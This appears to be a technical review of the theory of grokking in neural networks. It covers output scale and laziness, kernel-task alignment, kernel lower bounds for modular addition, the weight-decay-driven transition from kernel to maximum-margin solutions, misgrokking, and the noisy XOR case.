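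Dividing the learning rate by α² now creates a difference in speed instead of removing one. At α = 0.15, the rule makes the learning rate about 44 times as large. Common implementations of AdamW also multiply weight decay by the learning rate, so each step shrinks the weights 44 times as much. A 44-fold speed-up would by itself shorten a delay of 9,000 epochs to about 200, which is hard to see on a plot covering thousands of epochs.

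Singh and colleagues tested both choices of learning rate on a one-layer Transformer without layer normalization, trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. Under the η₀/α² rule, a larger α delayed generalization, as Kumar and colleagues had found, but the sizes of the weight updates differed greatly between runs. With a fixed learning rate of 0.001, the early updates had similar sizes, and a larger α instead made the network generalize sooner.

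| Loss and optimizer | Learning rate | Side effect of raising α | Time to generalize as α rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, gradient descent | η₀/α² | None on initial fitting speed | Longer |
| Cross-entropy, AdamW | η₀/α² | Smaller steps, less weight decay per step | Longer |
| Cross-entropy, AdamW | η₀ | Lower softmax temperature | Shorter |

Softmax turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Multiplying the scores by α is equivalent to dividing the softmax temperature by α, which makes the probabilities more extreme. Singh and colleagues attribute the reversed trend to this temperature effect. In separate runs, a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay also made generalization happen earlier, and the η₀/α² rule increases both when α is small. These increases are enough to explain the direction of the original Transformer result without any change in laziness.

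The same problem affects a related test. Kumar and colleagues removed the Transformer's delay by using five times more weight decay, then restored it by raising α from 0.5 to 1.4. Under the rule, that increase in α cuts the decay per step to about an eighth.

However, the fixed-rate runs don't show that laziness is irrelevant. They equalize the size of the weight updates, but a larger α still changes the temperature as well as how far the features must move. Singh and colleagues also limit their conclusion to Transformers that learn modular addition with adaptive optimizers. Their criticism doesn't apply to the polynomial and two-layer modular addition experiments, because both used gradient descent and squared error.

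### Layer normalization

Layer normalization adjusts a vector inside the network to a standard mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. This cancels most of any change in the vector's overall size. A network that uses layer normalization isn't homogeneous in all its weights, so the exchange between κ and α no longer holds exactly.

Singh and colleagues found that the position of normalization has a large effect on grokking even when the optimizer settings stay the same. The Transformer generalized earliest when only the inputs to its feed-forward block, the two-layer network that follows attention, were normalized. Also normalizing the attention inputs delayed generalization, and normalizing only the attention inputs was barely better than no normalization.

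In attention, queries and keys determine which tokens to read, and values determine what to copy from them. Singh and colleagues found that normalizing only the values greatly accelerated grokking. When they normalized only the queries and keys, the network failed to generalize within 10,000 epochs.

They suggest that the feed-forward block memorizes partly through the size of its inputs. To test this, they divided each input by its length and measured the training loss, without training the network on the altered inputs. In the network without normalization, this raised the loss sharply. The loss on the altered inputs rose during memorization and fell when the network grokked. So input size is a second candidate for what changes during the delay in a Transformer, and experiments that vary the embeddings or initial weights also change it.

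### What a clean test would hold fixed

A test of laziness has to change how far the features move while keeping other causes of delay the same. Runs at different α should start from the same function and reduce their training loss at the same initial speed. With AdamW, experimenters need to check that speed directly, because rescaling by a simple power of α doesn't guarantee it. They should also keep weight decay per unit of training time, the balance between layers, and the position of normalization the same. Squared error avoids the temperature problem if the labels stay the same size.

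The ratio of the time to generalize to the time to fit the training data is a better measure of delay than a number of steps, which changes with the learning rate. The ratio stays roughly the same if training simply runs faster. If a small α removes grokking, it should bring this ratio close to 1.

Finally, α is only a means of changing laziness, so the experiment has to measure laziness itself, using kernel distance. This is one minus the cosine similarity between the initial kernel and the current one, so it is unaffected by growth in the kernel's overall size. If laziness causes the delay, a larger α should leave the kernel distance small when the network first fits its training data, and the distance should rise before or together with test performance. Changing the label size or the initial weights should then cause about the same delay if it produces the same kernel movement.

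## Does the match between the initial kernel and the task predict the delay?

The output scale α sets how readily a network's features change, but how much they need to change depends on the task. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat kernel-task alignment, which measures how well the initial kernel suits the labels, as a second factor controlling grokking.

A poor match between the initial kernel and the task should matter for two reasons. When the kernel's eigenvalues are small along the target, the early kernel solution generalizes badly, which leaves more for later feature learning to improve. The weights also have to move farther to fit the labels, which can end the lazy phase.

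### How far the weights must move

Let J be the matrix whose rows are the initial gradients ∇f(w₀, xᵢ), one for each training example, so that K = JJᵀ. If the initial output is zero, the linearized network fits the labels when

J(w − w₀) = y.

Many weight changes satisfy this equation. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the rows of J, however, so w − w₀ = Jᵀa for some vector a. Substituting gives Ka = y, so a = K⁻¹y and

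|w − w₀|² = aᵀJJᵀa = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Kumar and colleagues state this result without deriving it and use yᵀK⁻¹y as a measure of task difficulty. In the earlier one-weight model α(w² − 1), the formula gives a movement of 1/(2α), which matches the linearized solutions.

A hard enough task breaks the linear approximation by itself, because the approximation holds only near w₀ and a large yᵀK⁻¹y means that the linearized solution lies far away. Kumar and colleagues call a task hard when yᵀK⁻¹y is much larger than 1, but this is only a rough guide, because the distance at which the approximation fails depends on how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. Multiplying the output by α divides yᵀK⁻¹y by α², so a large enough α makes training lazy again on any task for which yᵀK⁻¹y is finite.

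The long movements come late. If uⱼ is a unit eigenvector of K with eigenvalue Λⱼ, the movement that fits this part of the labels has size

(1 − e^(−Λⱼt)) |uⱼ · y| / √Λⱼ

after time t. Suppose that y has length 1, with 99% of its squared length along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 and 1% along one with eigenvalue 0.0001. Fitting the large part takes a squared distance of 0.99 and a time of about 1. Fitting the small part takes a squared distance of 100 and a time of about 10,000. The network can thus fit most of the labels while it is lazy and leave the lazy regime only when it works on the rest.

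These labels also have nearly the highest possible alignment for such a kernel (yᵀKy is 0.99), so high alignment doesn't guarantee a short distance. Low alignment does always imply a long distance, because yᵀK⁻¹y is at least 1/(yᵀKy) for labels of length 1.

### Changing the match in the polynomial model

In the polynomial model, the match depends on ε, the curvature of the activation. When ε is small, the alignment score is proportional to ε². When Kumar and colleagues varied ε with α fixed, a small ε produced a long delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, while with a large ε the test loss fell almost immediately. Across a grid of α and ε values, the delay was longest when α was large and ε was small.

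However, networks with a smaller ε ended with a lower test loss. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to bad initial features, which force the network to learn good ones. This is consistent with the earlier formulas, in which the weight matrix M has to gain |β|²/(αε) along β. When ε is large, this gain is small, and the network keeps more of its kernel solution, including the errors.

At fixed α, the same formulas imply that the weights grow along β at a rate proportional to ε, so halving ε halves this rate and doubles the gain that M needs. This is a confound, because slower feature learning could lengthen the delay even if the kernel solution generalized no worse. Varying ε while holding αε constant would at least keep the required gain the same.

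Kumar and colleagues also varied the labels without changing the network. They computed the kernel matrix at initialization and used one of its eigenvectors as the labels. The initial kernel is less aligned with the labels when that eigenvector has a smaller eigenvalue.

| Eigenvector used as labels | Result |
|---|---|
| 1st | Training and test loss fell together |
| 70th | Grokking |
| 100th | The network never generalized |

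For any fixed rank, a large enough training set made the training and test losses fall together, and for hard labels grokking appeared at intermediate sizes. Kumar and colleagues expect no amount of data to help if the rank grows with the number of examples, so that the labels are always the weakest eigenvector. But the weakest eigenvectors of a finite kernel matrix depend heavily on which inputs are in the sample. Labels set to these eigenvectors may follow no rule that extends to new inputs, so poor alignment may not be the only cause of the failure at rank 100.

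In a third experiment, they calculated the weights of a final solution and added a small multiple of them to the random initial weights. Even a small addition removed the early rise in test loss. This fits the account, because the addition makes the initial kernel favor the right direction. But M determines both the kernel and the output, so the addition also gives the network part of the solution and slightly lowers the initial loss. The experiment therefore can't show whether the rise disappeared because the kernel was better or because the network started with part of the features it needed.

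### Why modular addition is a bad match

Because the initial kernel of a very wide network depends only on which numbers two one-hot pairs share, it has the form

K = k₀ + k₁[a = a′] + k₂[b = b′] + k₃[a = a′ and b = b′],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a given answer c, the correct output is 1 wherever a + b leaves remainder c and 0 elsewhere. Each row and each column of the table contains c exactly once, so after subtracting the average, 1/p, every row and column sums to zero.

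Multiplying such a function by K and summing over the whole table cancels the first three terms, leaving k₃ times the function. The target is therefore an eigenfunction with eigenvalue k₃, the kernel's smallest. Every other function whose rows and columns sum to zero has the same eigenvalue, so the kernel is no better matched to addition than to any of them. These functions span (p − 1)² of the table's p² dimensions, or 9,216 of 9,409 when p = 97.

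Mohamadi and colleagues use the same symmetry to prove their bound on kernel methods. The argument is simplest in a version of the task where the network scores each triple (a, b, c) as right or wrong, so there are p³ possible examples.

1. **Shuffle the names.** Rename the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers, each with its own random permutation. With one-hot codes, this only reorders weights that all start from the same random distribution. Gradient descent and Adam therefore do equally well, on average, on the true table and on every shuffled one.
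2. **Count the functions available to a kernel.** A kernel's similarity measure doesn't depend on the labels, so neither does the n-dimensional space of functions that it can build from n training triples.
3. **Ask one space to fit every table.** Each shuffled table has p² ones among its p³ entries, so its total squared size is p². The average of all the tables accounts for only p of this. Each of the n dimensions can capture at most e^(2/(p−1))/p more, averaged over the tables.
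4. **Subtract what the kernel can capture.** Its expected squared error, summed over all triples, is at least

p² [1 − 1/p − (n/p³) e^(2/(p−1))],

compared with p² for a predictor that always outputs zero.

Renaming also makes no difference to a network that learns features. But the bound does not apply to such a network, because its features depend on the labels and so step 2 does not hold.

In the usual version of the task, where the network chooses an answer for each pair, one pair supplies p triples, so n/p³ becomes n/p². For p = 97 with half the table as training data, a kernel's squared error, averaged over all pairs including the training pairs, is at least 48% of the zero predictor's. If the kernel fits the training pairs exactly, its error on the unseen pairs is at least about 96% of the zero predictor's, so it has learned almost nothing about them.

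The bound's right-hand side is negative for the modular addition experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which used p = 23 and 90% of the table as training data. The theorem therefore can't explain why that network generalized late.

A kernel that generalizes poorly can still memorize its training data. For the triple version, Mohamadi and colleagues proved that the initial kernel of their two-layer network can fit any consistent labels once the width is on the order of n/p, up to a logarithmic factor. With fewer than n/(3p) hidden units, there are labels it can't fit.

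### How many examples a network needs

For networks outside the kernel regime, the proofs limit the largest absolute value of any weight. Mohamadi and colleagues chose this norm because earlier theory links it to the implicit bias of Adam and AdamW. In the triple version, they consider networks that fit the training data while keeping the largest weight nearly as small as possible. In the usual version, they consider networks whose margin is nearly as large as possible for a given largest weight.

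| Version of the task | Possible examples | Needed by a kernel | Enough for a bounded-norm network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each triple | p³ | A constant fraction of p³ | On the order of p² |
| Choose an answer for each pair | p² | A constant fraction of p² | On the order of p^(5/3) |

The last column leaves out logarithmic factors. If we also ignore the constants, p = 97 gives about 1% of the triples and 22% of the pairs. The fraction of pairs halves only when p becomes eight times as large.

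Mohamadi and colleagues show that suitable networks exist by building one from sines and cosines, with 8p hidden units and no weight larger than 1. They don't prove that training finds such a network. The theory requires that the largest weight not grow with p, and it didn't in their experiments, which used gradient descent with a tiny penalty on that weight.

### What the alignment score leaves out

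Alignment separated easy, delayed and impossible tasks in the eigenvector experiment, where dataset size and output scale were fixed. But changing the output scale α multiplies yᵀKy and ‖K‖ by the same factor, so the alignment stays the same even when α removes or lengthens the delay. Alignment also does not measure the number of training examples, which by itself determined whether the polynomial model failed, grokked or generalized immediately.

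A single alignment score can also hide the difficult part of a task. Kumar and colleagues call their score centered kernel alignment, but their formula doesn't subtract the average label. For their quadratic target in 100 dimensions, about 96% of yᵀKy comes from the nearly constant |x|² part of the target, while 99% of the difficulty measure yᵀK⁻¹y comes from the part that depends on the direction of β.

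A low score also doesn't always distinguish a task where generalization is delayed from one where it is impossible. Suppose every answer appears once in each row and column of a table, but the arrangement is otherwise random. The rows and columns sum to zero as they do for modular addition, so the alignment over the whole table is identical. A network can memorize part of the random table, but there is no arithmetic rule for working out the rest.

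Grokking can depend on which examples are in the training set, not only on how many there are. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97. It grokked when the split was random. When they put (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split and changed nothing else, validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs. The initial kernel and the full table are the same in both cases, so the kernel's alignment with the task over the full table can't predict the difference.

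A random half of the table contains at least one ordering of about 75% of the number pairs, while the symmetric half contains about 50%. Tian and colleagues attribute the failure to this kind of redundancy. Grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of mirrored pairs on the same side of the split toward 70%. But two-layer ReLU networks in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* generalized from 2,376 unordered pairs, about as many as the symmetric split provides.

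### Can alignment predict a time?

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* reports the closest test of whether alignment affects the time to grok, using addition modulo 97. The researchers trained 40 pairs of networks, with the same data and initial weights within each pair. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel, averaged by answer, toward the kernel of a separately trained teacher network. Both then trained on the same objective. On average, the networks without the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after 20,200 updates, and those with it after about 13,500.

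This experiment is better evidence for a causal effect than the ε sweep, because it kept the architecture, labels and later training the same. But the penalty changed many parts of the kernel at once, and the experiment covered only one task. The result supports the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish a rule for converting an alignment score into a number of steps.

The same paper does derive such a rule for a simplified model with weight decay, in which one kernel strength grows from an initial value to a threshold. Both values come from fitting the boundary between memorizing and grokking runs, not from measuring kernels. The fitted values, 0.92818 and 0.92849 in scaled units, differ by 0.03%, and the fit needed a correction factor of about 25 for the overall speed. The fit therefore tests how the delay depends on learning rate and weight decay, but not whether measured initial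 alignment predicts it.

A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study that predicts grokking times from initial alignment across different tasks. Recent work on the length of the delay uses other quantities. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) bases its law on weight norms, as its title indicates. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that initialization, signal strength, regularization and the ratio of examples to dimensions jointly determine whether and when grokking occurs in its model. A network in that model can learn the useful feature almost fully and still miss a target test accuracy because it has also fitted irrelevant features.

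*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) proves that training dynamics alone can't, in general, determine when generalization occurs, because the same training run can generalize on one distribution of test inputs and fail on another. An alignment score that uses only the training inputs has the same limitation. Kumar and colleagues compute their score on test inputs, which takes the test distribution into account but reduces it to one number.

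## What has been proved about the move from a kernel solution to a maximum-margin one?

An alignment score doesn't give a time for the transition, but for one class of networks a theorem does. Lyu and colleagues proved that a homogeneous network with large initial weights and small weight decay leaves its kernel solution at about time

(1/λ) log κ,

where κ is the initialization scale, λ is the weight decay, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With κ = 100 and λ = 0.001, the transition comes near time 4,605. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 460,000 steps.

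### The setting

The theorems cover networks of any homogeneity degree L whose output has continuous second derivatives with respect to the weights. Training starts from the weights κθ, where θ is a fixed set of weights for which the network outputs zero on every input. As κ grows, the weight decay λ shrinks as a fixed power of κ (for example, λ = κ^(−1.5), which is 0.001 when κ = 100). The weights follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps.

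For classification, Lyu and colleagues considered two classes, labeled 1 and −1, and the exponential loss e^(−yf), which behaves like logistic loss once an example is well inside the correct class. For regression, they used squared error. In both cases, the initial kernel must be able to fit the training data.

### Two solutions, one soon after the other

For any fixed c between 0 and 1, the network's predictions at time (1 − c)(1/λ) log κ approach those of a kernel method as κ grows. In classification, this method is the classifier with the largest margin on the initial gradients ∇f(θ, xᵢ). In regression, it uses the shortest vector h that satisfies ∇f(θ, xᵢ) · h = yᵢ for every training example.

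Between (1/λ) log κ and (1 + c)(1/λ) log κ, there is a moment at which the network is close to solving a different problem. For classification, that problem is to

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ f(w, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

In a homogeneous network, this is equivalent to maximizing the margin at a fixed weight norm. The regression version replaces the constraints with f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ. The kernel problem has fixed features, but here the gradients depend on w, so the network can reach a smaller norm by learning features that suit the labels.

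"Close to solving" means that the weights approach a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where, to first order, no small change in the weights lowers the norm without violating a constraint. In classification, only the direction of the weights has to approach such a point. The best solution is normally a KKT point, but the condition is rather weak because much worse solutions can satisfy it too.

Lyu and colleagues call the transition sharp because c can be arbitrarily small, so it takes up a vanishing fraction of the time before it. For κ = 100, λ = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the two times are 4,145 and 5,066.

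### How weight decay ends the kernel phase

Weight decay on its own multiplies every weight by e^(−λt). Write the weights at time t as

w = κe^(−λt)(θ + δ),

where δ measures how far they have turned from their initial direction. The output at θ is zero, so homogeneity and a first-order expansion give

f(w, x) ≈ (κe^(−λt))ᴸ ∇f(θ, x) · δ.

The factor in front is the effective output scale, which starts at κᴸ and falls steadily under weight decay. To produce outputs of size 1, the network needs a turn of about κ^(−L)e^(Lλt). (The main text of the paper has these exponents reversed, but the appendix derives this version.) For a network with L = 2, κ = 100 and λ = 0.001, ignoring constants, the numbers are:

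| Time | Weights, as a multiple of θ | Effective output scale | Turn needed to fit the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| 2,303 | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3,454 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4,605 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A turn of 0.0001 leaves the features almost unchanged. By time 4,605, the turn is as large as θ, so the linear approximation no longer holds. In classification, the outputs must grow somewhat beyond 1, which could end the kernel phase slightly earlier. That correction becomes negligible relative to log κ as κ grows.

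Standard proofs of kernel behavior require the weights to stay near their starting values. Here the weights shrink a hundredfold, and only their direction stays nearly constant. The kernel shrinks by a factor of 10,000, but kernel distance doesn't depend on the kernel's overall size and stays near zero. How far the weights have moved is therefore a poor measure of laziness in runs with weight decay.

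The proof for the later phase uses an energy argument. In regression, the total loss, including the weight penalty, has fallen to the order of λ by time (1/λ) log κ. Gradient flow lowers this loss at a rate equal to the squared norm of its gradient. At some moment in the next (c/λ) log κ units of time, that norm must be at most about λ/√(c log κ), because otherwise the loss would become negative. The gradient of the training loss then nearly cancels the gradient of the weight penalty, and this balance is the KKT condition.

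This argument guarantees that one such moment occurs, but not that the network stays there. The guarantee also improves very slowly as κ grows. Ignoring constants, the leftover gradient is λ/10 when c log κ = 100, which for c = 1 requires κ to be about 10⁴³. Real networks may do much better than this bound.

### Sparse classification

The theorems establish which solutions the network visits, but whether either solution generalizes depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues worked out examples of this.

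The first uses the diagonal linear network of Woodworth and colleagues, in which the coefficient of input k is uₖ² − vₖ². Its initial gradients are proportional to (x, −x), so the kernel solution is the linear classifier with the largest margin for a given sum of squared coefficients (the maximum L2 margin). In the later problem, coefficient k contributes uₖ² + vₖ² to the penalty. For a given coefficient, this contribution is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, and it then equals the coefficient's absolute value. The best solution of the later problem therefore has the largest margin for a given sum of absolute values (the maximum L1 margin), which favors using few inputs.

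In the experiment, each example had 100,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and only three determined the label. The network quickly fitted its 256 training examples without generalizing, and test accuracy later jumped to 100%.

A rough calculation puts the kernel solution's accuracy on new examples at only about 51% or 52%. In 100,000 dimensions, 256 random examples are almost at right angles to one another, so the maximum L2 margin classifier is close to the average of yᵢxᵢ. In this average, the three relevant inputs have coefficients of size about 0.5, and the others have random coefficients of size about 1/16. On a new example, the relevant inputs together contribute 0.5 or 1.5 toward the correct answer, while the other 99,997 add noise with a standard deviation of about 20.

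Lyu and colleagues' bounds show that, with k relevant inputs among d, on the order of kd examples are enough for the L2 solution and k² log d for the L1 solution. Ignoring constants, these are 300,000 and about 100 here. This difference is consistent with grokking, but it doesn't prove that this run should grok. The L2 bound is an upper bound, so it can't show that the L2 solution fails with fewer examples. With its constants included, the L1 bound only limits the test error to 3.7 at 256 examples, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

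A larger gap is that a KKT point need not be the global optimum. If uₖ and vₖ are both zero, the output's gradient with respect to them is also zero, so a network that ignores input k can still be at a KKT point. With so many inputs, a classifier can separate 256 examples without using any of the three relevant inputs. Some KKT points therefore generalize no better than chance. The network in the experiment did not converge to one of these, and Lyu and colleagues expect that existing techniques for diagonal networks could prove that it reaches the global optimum.

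This run also does not test the time formula. Its initial weight norm was 128 across 200,000 weights, so each weight started at about 0.29 and log κ is negative. The network was lazy because it had so many inputs that each coefficient needed to change only slightly.

### Misgrokking

If the order of the two solutions is what matters, some datasets should produce the opposite of grokking. Lyu and colleagues built one for the same kind of network. They drew a random direction, labeled Gaussian inputs by which side of the boundary perpendicular to it they fell on, and then moved the two classes 25 units apart along that direction. The true classifier has a very large L2 margin, but it uses many input coordinates, so its L1 margin may be small.

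With 32 training examples, the network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. Much later, test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, a change Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking.

This is good evidence that grokking depends on how well the late solution suits the data. The move toward a small L1 norm helped when the label depended on three inputs and hurt when it depended on many, so leaving the kernel regime is not an improvement in itself.

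### Completing a multiplication table

The second example is a regression task: filling in a 97 × 97 table whose entry in row i and column j is ij/97², given a random 5% of the entries. The model is W = UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are 97 × 97 weight matrices that both start as κ times the identity.

Here the kernel solution's failure can be proved without a statistical argument. At this initialization, the gradients for two different entries are orthogonal unless the entries are mirror images across the diagonal, so the kernel treats all other pairs as unrelated. Lyu and colleagues proved that in the kernel phase the model fits the observed entries and their mirror images and fills in zero everywhere else.

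The later problem minimizes the sum of the squared entries of U and V. Its best solution has the smallest possible nuclear norm, which favors matrices of low rank. For a symmetric matrix, the nuclear norm is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues. The multiplication table has rank one because all its rows are multiples of a single row.

Lyu and colleagues used κ = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1. Training loss was near its minimum after about 10 steps, but test loss fell only after about a million. The kernel explains the fast drop in training loss, since with about 470 observed entries, the error on a typical one should shrink by about 17% per step. The formula (1/λ) log κ is less accurate for the test loss, giving about 230,000 steps, roughly a quarter of the observed time. Since log κ is only 2.3 here, the terms the theorem neglects can easily be large enough to account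 for the gap.

For this model, Lyu and colleagues also proved that gradient flow eventually generalizes. If the starting matrices include a little random noise, training converges to a global minimum of the penalized loss. With high probability, the result is close to the true matrix if that matrix has low rank, its entries are sufficiently spread out, and the number of observed entries is at least on the order of d log² d, where d is the number of rows. They proved this by showing that every local minimum is global and every saddle point has a direction of descent.

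Early failure and eventual success have therefore both been proved for matrix completion. There is no proof that success comes soon after (1/λ) log κ, because the convergence theorem does not give a convergence time. The theorem may not cover the experiment either, because for d = 97, d log² d is about 2,000 before constants, more than four times the number of entries observed.

### Training without weight decay

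On modular addition, Lyu and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made test accuracy jump earlier, as the formula predicts. But when weight decay exceeded a small threshold, training accuracy eventually collapsed. In their main run, with a learning rate of 0.002, decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e every 5 million steps, about half the time the network took to generalize.

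Even without weight decay, training moves a classifier toward a large margin. Lyu and Li (2019) proved this for exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. Every limit point of the weights' direction is a KKT point of the margin maximization problem. Their gradient flow result includes ReLU networks.

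Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that the direction of the weights converges to a single limit rather than circling among several forever. The result holds for any network width or initialization, again starting from the moment when every example is classified correctly. They also trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on simple synthetic data. Its decision surface kept changing after it had classified every example correctly, and even at this width it didn't end up close to the kernel's maximum-margin solution.

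Without weight decay, the transition can be extremely slow. The gradient of the exponential loss is roughly proportional to the loss, so the margin grows more slowly as the fit improves, and outputs grow only about as fast as log t. The effective output scale also stays at κᴸ, because nothing shrinks the weights. The network leaves the kernel regime when its outputs become comparable to κᴸ, which takes a time on the order of e^(κᴸ). For κ = 100 and L = 2, that is e^10,000, compared with 4,605 when weight decay is λ = 0.001.

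Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, proved that the kernel regime ends at this point for diagonal linear networks, when the training loss is about e^(−κᴸ). In a small two-layer example with κ = 100, the network had moved noticeably away from the kernel solution only when the loss reached about 10^(−8,700). Getting close to the maximum L1 margin took a loss of about 10^(−4,000,000). Even at κ = 1, getting that close took a loss of 10^(−434), which is too small to store as a double-precision number.

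Moroshko and colleagues also described the path between the L2 and L1 solutions. If the examples nearest the decision boundary stay the same, a network with large κ passes continuously through intermediate solutions. When those examples changed in simulations, the network left this path for part of the way.

Lyu and colleagues saw the same slowness on modular addition. They set λ to zero and raised the learning rate as the loss fell to simulate very long times. Test accuracy rose from about zero to 100% between times 10^100 and 10^10,000. This still counts as grokking by the usual definition, but the rise was gradual, and no ordinary run would last long enough to show it.

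With squared error, by contrast, the outputs only have to match the labels, so they never grow to the size of κᴸ, and a sufficiently lazy network stays lazy forever. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial regression model still grokked without weight decay at moderate values of α, where the features could change before training error reached zero, so *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) goes too far in suggesting that regression can't grok without weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* also includes a theorem that guarantees grokking without weight decay under the assumptions of its model.

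### Label noise

Random noise in the labels can replace weight decay. Lyu and colleagues restate a result by Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora for the two-layer diagonal network. The target is a linear function of a few inputs. Training uses squared error on one example at a time and adds fresh Gaussian noise to the label at every step.

The network first reaches the solution that noiseless gradient flow would find, which fits the training data but has a large test loss. For a small learning rate η, it is still at that solution after η^(−a) steps, for any a between 1 and 2. On the scale of η^(−2) steps, the noise moves it along the set of solutions that fit the data, toward one with almost no test loss. Ignoring constants, this takes about a million steps when η = 0.001.

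Without weight decay, the transition is sharp only on a logarithmic time axis. Adding weight decay makes it sharp on a linear axis too, because the relevant times are then (1 − c) and (1 + c) times the same number.

### What a maximum-margin network does in modular addition

Margin maximization would explain grokking in modular addition if the maximum-margin network computed sums correctly on unseen pairs. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out what such a network looks like when it trains on the whole table. Their network has one hidden layer and squares the input to each hidden unit. Given the numbers a and b, a unit adds

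(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score for answer c, where u, v and w are lists of p weights each.

In every maximum-margin network with at least 4(p − 1) units, each active unit's three lists are cosine waves that share one frequency, and the network as a whole uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Expanding the square gives the product 2u_a v_b w_c. With the right phases, this product contains cos(2πζ(a + b − c)/p), where ζ is the frequency, and this term is largest when c is the correct answer. Combining units with different phases and frequencies cancels the unwanted terms.

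Each unit uses a single frequency in the maximum-margin solution because splitting its norm between frequencies reduces the margin. A unit's average contribution to the margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency. Suppose a unit divides its squared norm equally between two frequencies. Each strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product falls by a factor of about 2.8, and their sum is about 71% of what a single frequency would give. Networks that mix frequencies can also classify the whole table correctly, but with a smaller margin.

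The theorem uses an unusual norm of the weights, the cube root of the sum of the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with a small penalty on this norm, the networks approached the predicted margin, and each unit had almost all of its power at one frequency. With ReLU units and an ordinary L2 penalty, each unit typically had about 90% of its power at one frequency, so the theorem's description is approximately right outside its assumptions.

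This explains why trained networks contain waves, but not why they generalize, because a network trained on the whole table has no unseen pairs. Mohamadi and colleagues' bound covers partial tables, but it requires a nearly maximal margin relative to the largest single weight. Lyu and colleagues' theorem guarantees only a KKT point, and it uses the L2 norm. The three results fit together well as an explanation, but they use different norms and don't combine into a proof that a network groks modular addition.

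### From the theorems to networks that grok

Lyu and colleagues' theorems don't cover their own modular addition network, because it uses ReLU, which isn't smooth, and has 97 output classes instead of two. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the generalized gradients that Lyu and Li used could remove the smoothness condition, but they don't prove this. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) applies the theorem to ReLU networks only as a heuristic, because ReLU isn't smooth.

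Gradient flow is another idealization. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* instead bounds the delay from above and below for stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and finite steps. In these bounds, the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the weight norms before and after the transition. The time (1/λ) log κ has a similar form, because weight decay has to shrink the weights by a factor of about κ. The newer bounds cover only how long the transition takes, whereas Lyu and colleagues' theorems also identify the solutions before and after it.

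*To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves grokking from start to finish for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. With small weight decay, the model first reaches the overfitted solution that it would find without decay. It later approaches the solution with the smallest norm, which training from zero weights would have found. This proof supports the idea that weight decay slowly removes the influence of the initial weights, but it isn't a case of feature learning because the features stay the same throughout.

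The same paper lists a complete proof of lazy-to-rich grokking in neural networks as an open problem. Lyu and colleagues' matrix completion result comes close but lacks a limit on how long training takes to recover the matrix. A proof for an ordinary nonlinear network would also have to show that training reaches a KKT point that generalizes.

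## How can a network grok noisy XOR data without weight decay?

Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained on noisy XOR data by plain gradient descent, without weight decay, at first fails to generalize and later succeeds. The network fits every training label when its training loss has hardly fallen, so the gradients are still almost as large as at the start and keep changing the features.

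### The data and the theorem

The inputs come from four Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. The clusters centered at μ₁ and −μ₁ have label 1, and those centered at μ₂ and −μ₂ have label −1, where μ₂ is orthogonal to μ₁. All four centers are the same distance |μ| from the origin, and the noise around them has variance 1 in every direction. This is a version of XOR (exclusive or), the standard example of a rule that no linear classifier can learn. A small constant fraction of the training labels are flipped.

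The network is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x),

where each output weight aⱼ is randomly 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. Only the vectors wⱼ train, on the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)).

A network that fits all of these labels has memorized some errors. Overfitting of this kind is catastrophic if the network then does no better than guessing on new inputs, and benign if its test error is still close to the best possible. The theorem says that, with high probability, the network goes from one to the other:

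- After one step, it classifies every training example according to its given label, flipped or not. Its error on new, correctly labeled inputs is close to 50%.
- From Cn^0.01 steps to √n steps, where C is a large constant, it still fits every training label, but its test error is close to zero.

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues used 200 training examples in 40,000 dimensions, 1,000 hidden units and 5% flipped labels.

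### Why the first step only memorizes

The outputs start near zero, where the slope of the logistic loss has size 1/2 for every example. After one step, unit j therefore has the weights

wⱼ ≈ (ηaⱼ/2n) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ yᵢ xᵢ,

where sᵢⱼ is 1 if example i activated the unit at initialization and 0 otherwise. The initial weights drop out because the theorem assumes that they are tiny compared with this step.

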